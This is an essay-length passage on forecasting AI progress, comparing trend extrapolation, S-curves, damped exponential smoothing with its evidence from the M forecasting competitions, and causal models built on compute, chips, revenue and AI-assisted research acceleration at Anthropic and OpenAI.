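The usual reply is that the AI winters were slumps in funding and reputation, and are hard to find in measurements of what AI could do. A graph of computer chess strength shows no clear break during either one. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, three years before the second winter ended.

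This reply has two weaknesses. Chess programs improved partly because of faster processors, which the computer industry would have developed without any AI research. Today's developers depend on chips and data centres built specifically for AI, so a loss of investor confidence would harm progress much more directly than it did in chess. Chess is also only one measure, and other parts of the field may well have stalled.

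Even taken at face value, the winters are evidence of pauses rather than a ceiling, since progress resumed after both. They also don't make an imminent pause very likely. Two winters began in the 51 non-winter years since the field got its name in 1956. That is about 4% a year, or 8% over two years, compared with the 22% that the Lindy rule gives for the end of the current trend. Two cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but a sceptic who wants a higher figure has to show that 2026 resembles 1974 or 1987.

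### What a saturation forecast has to include

Pearl and Reed's forecast was wrong, but it was specific enough for anyone to check against the next census. It gave a population ceiling of 197 million, a reason for that ceiling, and a population for every year along the way. A forecast that AI progress will saturate likewise needs a ceiling, a reason for it and a rough date.

The date follows from the ceiling. If a quantity on a logistic curve now has the value y, and its early doubling time is d, then

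time until the inflection point = d × log2(K/y - 1)

where K is the ceiling. The table applies this to the time horizon, starting from the five hours and twenty minutes of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The ceilings are only illustrations.

| If AI never completes tasks longer than | Inflection point at 196 days per doubling | Inflection point at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | July 2028 | February 2027 |
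| A working year (2,000 hours) | June 2030 | December 2027 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | April 2032 | October 2028 |

The sceptic's estimate of the ceiling can be wrong by a factor of ten and the date moves by less than two years. The disagreement over what AI will be able to do by then is much larger. In the first row, AI would be doing tasks about two weeks long, and in the last row, tasks five years long.

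The hardest part of a saturation forecast is giving a reason for the ceiling. The curve alone can't provide one, because Verhulst got two different ceilings for Belgium's population from much the same data. Nobody has yet found a finite resource that growth in the time horizon is using up, or a physical law that limits the horizon to a month or a year. Rising cost is a better candidate, but then the ceiling depends on the budget, and sceptics have to say how much they expect developers to spend.

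## The case for damping: assume the trend weakens gradually

A forecaster may doubt that a trend will continue at full strength without knowing where or when it will level off. Damping expresses that doubt by making each period's forecast growth a little smaller than the last. Its supporters rely on its track record rather than a general theory of why trends weaken. Since 1982, researchers have tested simple forecasting methods on thousands of series by holding back the last few values, and methods that damp the trend have usually been more accurate than both those that continue it unchanged and those that ignore it.

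Most of those series come from business and economics, so the record helps in forecasting AI progress only if it also holds for a quantity that grows much faster.

### A running level and a running slope

The damped trend is a form of exponential smoothing, in which a forecaster keeps a running estimate and corrects it a little whenever a new figure arrives. Gardner's *Exponential smoothing* (2005) traces exponential smoothing in general to Robert Brown's work tracking submarines for the US Navy in 1944. Brown later adapted it to forecast the Navy's demand for spare parts.

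The simplest version has only a level, S. When a new observation X arrives, the forecaster moves the level part of the way towards it:

new S = αX + (1 - α) × old S

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the level moves. Each observation's influence shrinks by a constant factor per period, and the "exponential" in the method's name refers to this decay, not to exponential growth. The forecast for every future period is the latest level, which is a flat line on a chart.

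In the 1950s Charles Holt added a running slope, T, for series that rise or fall:

new S = αX + (1 - α)(old S + old T)

new T = γ(new S - old S) + (1 - γ) × old T

Suppose the level is 100, the slope is 10, and α and γ are both 0.5. The forecaster expects 110 but observes 120. The new level is 115, halfway between the two. The level has risen by 15 instead of 10, so the new slope is 12.5. Holt's forecast for m periods ahead is S + mT, which gives 127.5 for the next period and 240 for the tenth.

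### Gardner and McKenzie's change

Holt's straight lines did badly at long range in the first Makridakis competition, one of a series of tests that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. They typically overshot. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, therefore shrank the slope by a factor φ in every period of the forecast:

forecast m periods ahead = S + T(φ + φ² + ... + φ^m)

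The value of φ determines the shape of the forecast. With φ at 0.9, the forecast in the example is 126 for the next period and 188 for the tenth, and it never reaches 227.5. Gardner and McKenzie also multiply the old slope by φ in the two updating equations.

| φ | Shape of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | Flat at the current level S |
| Between 0 and 1 | Rises by smaller and smaller steps towards S + Tφ/(1 - φ) |
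| 1 | Holt's straight line, S + mT |
| Above 1 | Rises by larger and larger steps |

Gardner and McKenzie thought values above 1 were probably dangerous in an automatic system, and kept φ between 0 and 1.

The forecaster can have a computer estimate φ from past data instead of choosing it by judgment. The computer tries many values and keeps the one that would have best predicted each observation from the ones before it. The estimate should be close to 1 for a strong, steady trend and much lower for a noisy or erratic one, so the method doesn't automatically slow every trend down.

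Gardner wanted a damped trend because he ran forecasting projects for the Navy, where overestimating demand for repair parts filled warehouses with stock nobody needed. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, recalls a test on a real inventory system where the damped trend cut investment in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with simple smoothing. Holt's straight line consistently overestimated demand and would have required absurdly large stocks.

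### An average over sudden stops

Few trends fade as smoothly as the formula implies. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) also interpret φ as the chance that the trend survives each period. The trend then lasts an average of φ/(1 - φ) periods before it changes, which is nine periods if φ is 0.9 and one if φ is 0.5. Gardner thinks it would be foolish to extrapolate any trend when φ is 0.5.

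Suppose growth stops completely when the trend ends. The chance that the trend is still running in the third period is φ³, so the average growth in that period, over all possible futures, is Tφ³, the same amount the damped forecast adds. A smooth damped curve can therefore be an average of many futures in which the trend runs at full strength and then suddenly stops.

This matters to anyone who wants to know the chance of reaching a high level soon. If a quantity has been doubling every year and φ is 0.9, the damped forecast after six years is 4.2 doublings. But there is a 53% chance that the trend will last all six years and produce six doublings. Someone who looked only at the damped curve might conclude that six doublings in six years were unlikely.

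It also brings damping closer to the Lindy rule. A φ of 0.88 per year matches that rule's 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years. The yearly risk stays constant with a fixed φ, while under the Lindy rule it falls with every year that the trend survives. Over the next ten years, average growth under the Lindy rule equals about six years of the current trend, compared with about five under the fixed φ. Over thirty years, it equals about 12 years of the current trend, compared with about seven.

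### The test on 1,001 series

Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on the 1,001 series from the first competition, which covered company sales, industry sales, national economies and populations. They fitted it to the earlier part of each series, then forecast the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly one and the last 18 of each monthly one. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value. The last column shows the results from the competition organisers' own run of Holt's method.

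| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Straight line | Straight line, original competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 21.6 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 48.3 |
| All | 16.2 | 18.1 | 22.9 |

Damping cut the average error by about a tenth overall and by an eighth at 18 periods. Changing only how the forecaster chose the straight line's starting level and slope had already made a bigger difference, halving the error at 18 periods.

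The median error fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so damping made little difference to a typical series. It helped mostly by preventing a few very large mistakes. The measure also favours low forecasts, because a forecast ten times too high counts as a 900% error, while one ten times too low counts as a 90% error.

The gains also depended on the kind of data. In a subset of 111 series, the fitting procedure damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly trends, which were erratic, and the forecasts improved. Most of the 20 yearly series had strong trends. The procedure damped only about 20% of those, and its forecasts were on average about as accurate as the straight line.

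On the same subset, a commercial system by Rudolf Lewandowski damped the trend in every series, with more damping for noisy series. It generally had the lowest median error but did poorly by mean error, because damping every trend produced some extremely large errors. Gardner and McKenzie found that its long-range forecasts fell well below the data when a series had a strong trend.

### Half the slope: the M3 competition

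The third competition, M3, whose results were published in 2000, compared 24 methods on 3,003 series. When Gardner and McKenzie later fitted the damped trend to those series, the fitted trend had some damping in 84% of them. In about half of these, according to Gardner, the damping was so strong that hardly any trend remained. Only about 12% of all the series kept a full trend.

Yearly series were again different. The procedure left the trend undamped in 29% of them, compared with 5% of monthly series. When Gardner and McKenzie estimated the starting level and slope from the whole series instead of its first five values, the figures were 43% and 21%.

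The Theta method was the most accurate in M3, ahead of the damped trend and more elaborate methods. *The Optimised Theta Method* (Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2015) describes it step by step. After removing any seasonal pattern, the forecaster fits a straight line through the whole series, then makes a second version of the series in which every departure from that line is twice as large. The forecaster extends the straight line as it is and forecasts the second series with simple smoothing, which gives a flat line. The final forecast is the average of these two lines.

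One of the two forecasts has the full slope and the other is flat, so their average has half the slope. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah proved in 2003 that the procedure is equivalent to simple smoothing plus half the slope of the fitted line. Gardner remarks that nobody knows why half should be better than any other fraction.

Theta weakens a trend immediately and then keeps the slope constant, so its forecasts have no limit. If Theta and a damped trend start from the same slope and φ is 0.9, Theta gives the lower forecast for the first 13 periods and the higher one after that.

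### M4 and after

The fourth competition, M4, took place in 2018 and used 100,000 series. The table gives average errors in M3 and M4 for four ways of treating a trend. The M3 figures come from Fioruci and colleagues, and the M4 figures come from *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), which replicated the competition. The percentage error measure is symmetric, so a forecast ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low.

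| Treatment of the trend | M3, yearly | M3, all | M4, yearly | M4, quarterly | M4, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple smoothing) | 17.8 | 15.2 | 16.4 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| Full (Holt) | 19.6 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| Damped | 17.2 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Half (Theta) | 16.7 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 13.0 |

This is the best evidence for damping. The damped trend beat both the full trend and no trend in every column, on a measure that does not favour low forecasts. Its success on the 645 yearly series in M3 also suggests that the 20 yearly series in 1985 were too few to show a benefit. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) found Theta more accurate than simple smoothing on the yearly series from M3, M4 and a collection of tourism data.

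The full trend came last in every M4 column, but that result depends on the measure. Another measure divides each error by the average change from one period to the next in the past data. By that measure, the full trend beat no trend on yearly M4 series, with an error of 3.75 against 3.98, and the damped trend beat both with 3.50. The competitions therefore support using part of the trend rather than ignoring it.

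M4's baseline was the naive forecast, which repeats the last value after adjusting for the season. Only one of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat it, and none beat a benchmark that averaged three smoothing forecasts, one with no trend, one with a full trend and one with a damped trend. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and his forecasts were almost 10% more accurate than the averaged benchmark.

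In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) tested leading methods from the M1, M3 and M4 competitions on the data from all three and found that none was best everywhere. Simple smoothing with no trend had been the best method in 1982, but it did poorly on the later data on the measure that divides forecast errors by the size of past changes. Theta was less competitive outside M3. The method that placed second in M4, a weighted combination of other methods, did best in almost every case.

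M5 and M6 provide little evidence about long trends. Machine learning dominated M5, which used about 42,000 series of Walmart's daily sales, with information on prices and promotions. Entrants could learn from thousands of related products, but forecasters of AI progress have only one history to learn from. M6 asked for forecasts of 50 shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, whose prices already reflect what investors expect.

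Newer neural networks have not made the simple methods obsolete. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, tested Google's TimesFM-3, a network that can forecast series it has never seen. On 1,000 monthly M4 series, it performed about as well as the entries that placed fifth to seventh in 2018. The study also used artificial logistic series that had already passed the inflection point. In one such test, the naive forecast had more than five times the error of the best method because growth had not finished. A program that could choose between damped and undamped smoothing had about twice the error of the best method. So even when a trend is saturating, ignoring it can produce a larger error than damping it badly.

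### The advice to be conservative

Some forecasters recommend damping on principle, without first fitting φ. Steven Schnaars reviewed 30 years of published forecasts about new technologies, products and markets in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, and found that most had been too high. He advised readers to cut any trend estimate they receive, however sophisticated the forecaster, and to be "especially suspicious of forecasts that are based on accelerating trends in growth".

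This evidence is more relevant to AI than the evidence from spare parts, but it probably exaggerates the problem. People publish forecasts about technologies that excite them, so a review of published forecasts will include many technologies that disappointed and few that exceeded expectations. Makridakis and colleagues give examples of forecasters underestimating technologies. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share, and technology forecasters failed to foresee the spread of the computer, the internet and the mobile phone even a few decades ahead.

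In 2015, Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe made conservatism the "Golden Rule" of forecasting and listed four situations in which to damp a trend. Gardner supported the general idea but objected to three of the four.

| When to damp | Gardner's response |
|---|---|
| The series is variable or unstable | He agrees, but would let a fitted φ decide how much |
| The trend runs against its known causes | Forecasters would have to detect changes in the causes as they happen, or predict them |
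| The forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back | Too cautious, because a short history can come with strong reasons to expect growth |
| The recent trend differs from the long-term trend, in which case damp towards the long-term one | He knows of no evidence for it, and a lasting change also looks like a short-term departure at first |

Gardner took his example of a short history from his own work for airlines. Mergers and new rules often left him with little relevant data on how many frequent-flyer miles customers would redeem, but he had good reason to expect growth throughout the forecast period.

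The last two rules apply to METR's time horizon. The data begin in 2019, so the third rule would damp any forecast that goes beyond about 2034. The fourth would pull the fast pace since 2024 back towards the slower long-run pace. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast did something similar, and she soon thought it too conservative. That is only one case, and Gardner's objection can also support a lower forecast, since he mentions products at the end of their growth phase, for which damping back to the long-term trend would make the forecast too high.

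### How far the record carries over to AI

The competitions show that for ordinary business and economic series, projecting part of a trend usually works better than projecting all of it, up to six years ahead for yearly data and 18 months for monthly data. AI progress has been much faster than growth in those series. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) closely imitated the yearly M4 data with artificial series that grew by about 3% a year, with random variation of about 6%. At 3% a year, a quantity takes 23 years to double, so a six-year forecast covers about a quarter of a doubling. METR's time horizon grows that much in seven weeks at its long-run pace.

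Whether to damp the trend matters little when a series grows slowly. If a series keeps growing by 3% a year, a forecaster who halves the trend will be 9% too low after six years, while random variation alone typically moves such a series by about 15%. If the series stops growing immediately, a forecaster who kept the full trend will be about 20% too high. For a quantity that doubles every year, the same two mistakes make the forecast too low by a factor of eight or too high by a factor of 64. The competitions contain too few such series to show which mistake is more likely.

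Speed also makes it important to say what the forecaster is damping. Holt's straight line adds the same amount in every period, so it is not an exponential trend. The damped trend introduced at the start of this discussion, which shrinks the number of doublings each year, belongs to a later method by James Taylor. His method keeps a running growth ratio R in place of a slope and damps that:

forecast m periods ahead = S × R^(φ + φ² + ... + φ^m)

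This amounts to damping the straight line on a logarithmic chart. The table shows both kinds of damping for the made-up series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The forecasts in ordinary units start from the last yearly increase, 16.

| Forecast | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Damped in logarithms, φ = 0.9 | 60 | 412 | 1,861 |
| Halved in logarithms | 45 | 181 | 1,024 |
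| Straight line in ordinary units | 48 | 112 | 192 |
| Damped in ordinary units, φ = 0.9 | 46 | 91 | 126 |

After ten years, the damped forecast in logarithms is almost ten times as high as the undamped straight line in ordinary units. So the finding that damping beats a full trend mostly concerns straight-line trends, which already grow far more slowly than exponentials. A sceptic can fairly reply that if straight lines overshot in the competitions, exponentials would have overshot by more.

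The M4 data favour logarithms, though. Castle and colleagues tried a very simple method that halves the average growth in logarithms. Its error on the yearly series was 13.6%, compared with 14.4% for ordinary Theta. In their artificial data, its advantage over Theta grew from 4% to 26% as average growth rose from 1% to 5% a year. But halving the growth also reduced accuracy more as growth rose. At 1% growth, the simple method was about as accurate as a more flexible combination of damped forecasts, but at 5% its error was 13% higher.

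A forecaster might damp a trend because the measured slope could be wrong or the true slope could change. The first reason is strong in M4, where random variation is twice as large as a typical year's growth, but weak for the long-run trend in the time horizon, because Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time fairly precisely. The case for damping forecasts of AI progress therefore depends on the chance that the trend will change, and the competitions provide little evidence about that chance for a technology in the middle of a boom.

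Gardner and McKenzie's procedure would probably damp the time horizon trend very little, because the trend is steep and has recently sped up, and the procedure sets φ near 1 for strong trends. Gardner recommends running the damped trend first but concedes that it may forecast too low in strongly trending series. Anyone who cites the competitions as a reason to expect much slower AI progress is therefore recommending that forecasters damp every trend, regardless of the data. Theta's success supports that policy for slow, noisy series, but Lewandowski's large errors count against it for strongly trending ones.

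A forecaster who still wants to damp has to choose φ without much help from the data, and the unit of time matters as much as the number. If φ is 0.9 per year, total future growth equals nine years of growth at the current pace, or about 17 doublings of the time horizon at 196 days each. If it is 0.9 per month, the total is only nine months' worth, or less than 1.5 doublings. The forecasting competitions don't settle the choice, because each φ describes the series it was fitted to.

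Forecasters can also choose φ using the formula for the average run. If comparable trends lasted L years on average before they changed, φ should be L/(L + 1) per year. An average run of five years gives 0.83, and one of 20 years gives 0.95. For AI, L would have to come from the histories of other fast-growing technologies.

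## The case for modelling the causes of AI progress instead

The Lindy rule, the S-curve and the damped trend all use little besides the past values of a series. Forecasters who model causes think these methods leave out most of what people know about AI. Companies publish what they spend, analysts count chips and data centres, and evaluators have begun to estimate how much AI helps with AI research. A forecaster who knew how these inputs would change, and how progress depends on them, would not have to guess how long a typical trend lasts.

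Such forecasts often start from effective compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in algorithms that let developers get the same result from less computation. Because the two multiply, their doublings add:

doublings of effective compute = doublings of training compute + doublings of algorithmic efficiency

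If training compute doubles twice a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles once, effective compute grows eightfold a year. If training compute slows to one doubling a year and algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at the same pace, effective compute grows fourfold. We can't estimate the effect of a change like this from a curve fitted to past capabilities. Such estimates matter because some inputs now point towards slower progress and others towards faster.

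### Chips, power and money

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any such slowdown could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, which has just begun to ship.

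Training compute for leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, which is faster than chip supply is growing now. It can keep growing at that pace only if training runs use an increasing share of the chips. If the largest training run today used 5% of the world's new chip capacity, and both trends continued, the largest run would need all of the new capacity within four to six and a half years. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so chip supply would start to limit training runs well before then.

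Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Better hardware therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in performance, and bigger budgets accounted for the rest. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, performance would double about every three years.

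The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If cost and power both doubled every year until March 2030, the leading machine would cost $224 billion and need 9.6 gigawatts. That is nearly as much power as all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put at just over 10 gigawatts.

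The companies building the largest data centres have not slowed down so far. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the builders are getting closer to the limits of what they can pay for. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, companies have to use savings, borrow or sell shares, which they can do only while investors expect AI to earn the money back.

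Revenue gives investors some reason for confidence. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual pace in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it, as in Yule's mixture of two populations. A curve fitted to the totals would keep steepening, but even if Anthropic never slowed, this shift alone could not make the total grow faster than tenfold a year, and three years at that rate would multiply revenue by a thousand.

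This example shows what a forecaster gains by modelling the causes of a trend. The approach helps less in forecasting how a compute shortage would affect AI capabilities, because nobody knows how much algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Researchers test ideas by training models, so with less compute they may find fewer improvements.

The table shows how much this affects the time needed to get from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours and twenty minutes to a working month. The calculation starts from METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and assumes that the horizon grows in step with effective compute.

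| Training compute doubles every | If algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth | If algorithms supplied half of past progress and keep their pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, as in the past | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 9 months | 4.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 years | 17.5 years | 4.6 years |

A severe slowdown in compute delays the result by about two years in one column and about fifteen years in the other. Both columns are consistent with the past because compute and algorithms grew together, so forecasters can't tell from that history what happens to one when the other slows.

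Recent events seem to fit the right-hand column better. Growth in chip supply fell sharply after 2023, yet AI capabilities improved faster. But this was not a clean test, because the chips companies bought in 2023 took time to install and developers were also changing how they trained models.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

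METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an ability index that gives a score with no fixed maximum, inferred from results on many benchmarks of different difficulty. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

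METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, and METR is right in guessing that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. If the pace has really risen to only 1.4 times the old one, the same share means AI's help adds only about a third of the old pace.

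Outsiders can't check the 80% guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make the work hard to verify (White, 2026).

After the assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a less dramatic explanation in an entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The pace of progress on ability indices roughly doubled in 2024, but the acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of it. Anthropic had its own doubling in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for succeeding.

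dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found another pattern that fit well: a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before.

These explanations fit much the same data points but lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic adopted a training method late, its trend line has become steeper and should now stay straight. If the cause was a bigger model, the boost won't repeat unless the next model is bigger again. If AI's help is the main cause, better models should help more, and the line should keep getting steeper. METR saw evidence that its critics have not seen, which counts in favour of its view, and it agrees that other factors contributed in late 2025. But the public scores alone are not enough to choose between the explanations.

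### How much faster must researchers be working?

If AI's help has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, estimates that it made them about ten times as fast.

The first step is to separate algorithms from compute. If training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. To double the overall rate of progress, they must improve three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of it, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

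Next, researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Cotra assumes a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, with equal weight on labour and on compute for experiments:

pace of algorithmic progress = (research labour)^0.5 × (compute for experiments)^0.5

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

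Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the speed-up may have to be around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

The agreement between the two figures depends on the labour exponent of 0.5, which Cotra chose for simplicity. For algorithms to improve two and a half times as fast as before, researchers would need to be 3.7 times as fast if the exponent were 0.7 and 21 times as fast if it were 0.3, even before counting the loss of easy ideas.

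An estimate based on code output gives a lower figure. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) considered a case in which the researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI multiplies their code output by eight. This would speed up their work overall by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9, depending on the formula. The true figure could be higher, because the calculation leaves out any help with tasks other than coding, or lower, because AI may write longer code that does no more than shorter code would.

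METR had hoped to measure the speed-up by having developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this method no longer works well. Some developers refused to take part, or left out the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. Many also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is a poor measure of the speed-up. Forecasters have therefore lost their best measure of the speed-up, which has recently started to matter.

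### OpenAI's sudden gain in pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

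Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

A forecaster who had seen only the earlier part of this record would probably have predicted little further progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years because the company improved the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were similar, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an ability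 index and o3 scored 149.

Overall progress continued for nearly three years while one of its main sources contributed very little. This weakens the case for predicting a slowdown in AI from a limit on one input. It also raises a problem for causal modellers, because outsiders learned about the stall only after it had ended. Forecasters can't use a company's measurements of an input until the company publishes them.

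The size of the break is also open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its code sample is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it.

Even if the break is real, AI's help with research may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The company could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, on a large stock of computing power that it had not been able to use well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, around the time of the break, as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has caught up.

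The ability indices have not shown a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR put forward in December to explain this. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, the units in which they write, and that a measure of how well they predict text may not capture this difference.

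*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own record of pretraining loss in December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A causal model of AI progress needs a separate account of reinforcement learning, which neither record provides.

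### When progress speeds up progress

Suppose AI does help to improve AI. Whether growth then accelerates depends on whether each improvement helps researchers more than the loss of easy ideas holds them back. A simple model puts both effects into one number, b:

growth rate of y = g × y^b

Here y is the level of AI capability, starting at 1, and g is its initial growth rate. If b is zero, the growth rate stays constant and y grows exponentially. As y rises, the growth rate increases if b is positive and decreases if b is negative. In the table, y would double every year at its initial growth rate.

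| b | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Level after 5 years | Level after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.1 | Falls by 7% | 20 | 194 |
| 0 | None | 32 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | Rises by 7% | 70 | 135,000 |

After ten years, the highest forecast is almost 700 times the lowest. With b at 0.1, y becomes infinite after 14.4 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so something the model leaves out has to stop the growth first. The formula can still describe the years before then fairly well.

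A steady exponential needs b to be exactly zero, and economists have found the same problem in their models of long-run growth. A report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviews these models and finds that most produce steady growth only if some parameter has one precise value. Growth heads towards infinity if the value is slightly higher and fades away if it is slightly lower. Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that this holds for a wide class of models. Pietro Peretto built a model in 2020 that avoids the problem, because new firms keep spreading research more thinly as the economy grows. But it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, which the report finds implausible.

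Someone who models causes would therefore expect a trend to continue only under particular conditions, though those conditions can last for a long time. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Open Philanthropy finds it most convincing that a growing number of researchers has made up for ideas getting harder to find. That balance would end if the number of researchers stopped growing, or if AI suddenly multiplied the number of researchers.

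The longer history of the world economy fits a positive b better. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. More people had more ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. This feedback, which underlies von Foerster's forecast, broke down around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. The report argues that AI could restore it, because an economy can build more AI systems whenever output rises. It concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

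METR's assessment is weak evidence that b is positive for AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says METR was referring to the next year. The evidence is weak because bottlenecks often stay hidden until growth reaches them, and because the doubling of progress that METR measured is a single step, which is not enough to estimate how later steps will differ.

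### Does the time horizon have to become infinite?

METR has made an argument for faster-than-exponential growth that doesn't depend on feedback. An AI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build such an AI, the time horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

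Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, objects that an infinite horizon would require perfect reliability. Any real system makes mistakes, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. An AI that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks would succeed at only about 90% of ten-million-year tasks, even if each were just ten of the shorter tasks in a row. Its success rate would fall to 50% at 69 million years, so its horizon would be enormous but finite.

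The objection is easy to state as a formula. If an AI makes a fatal mistake with a small probability p in each hour of a task, then

50% time horizon = 0.693/p hours

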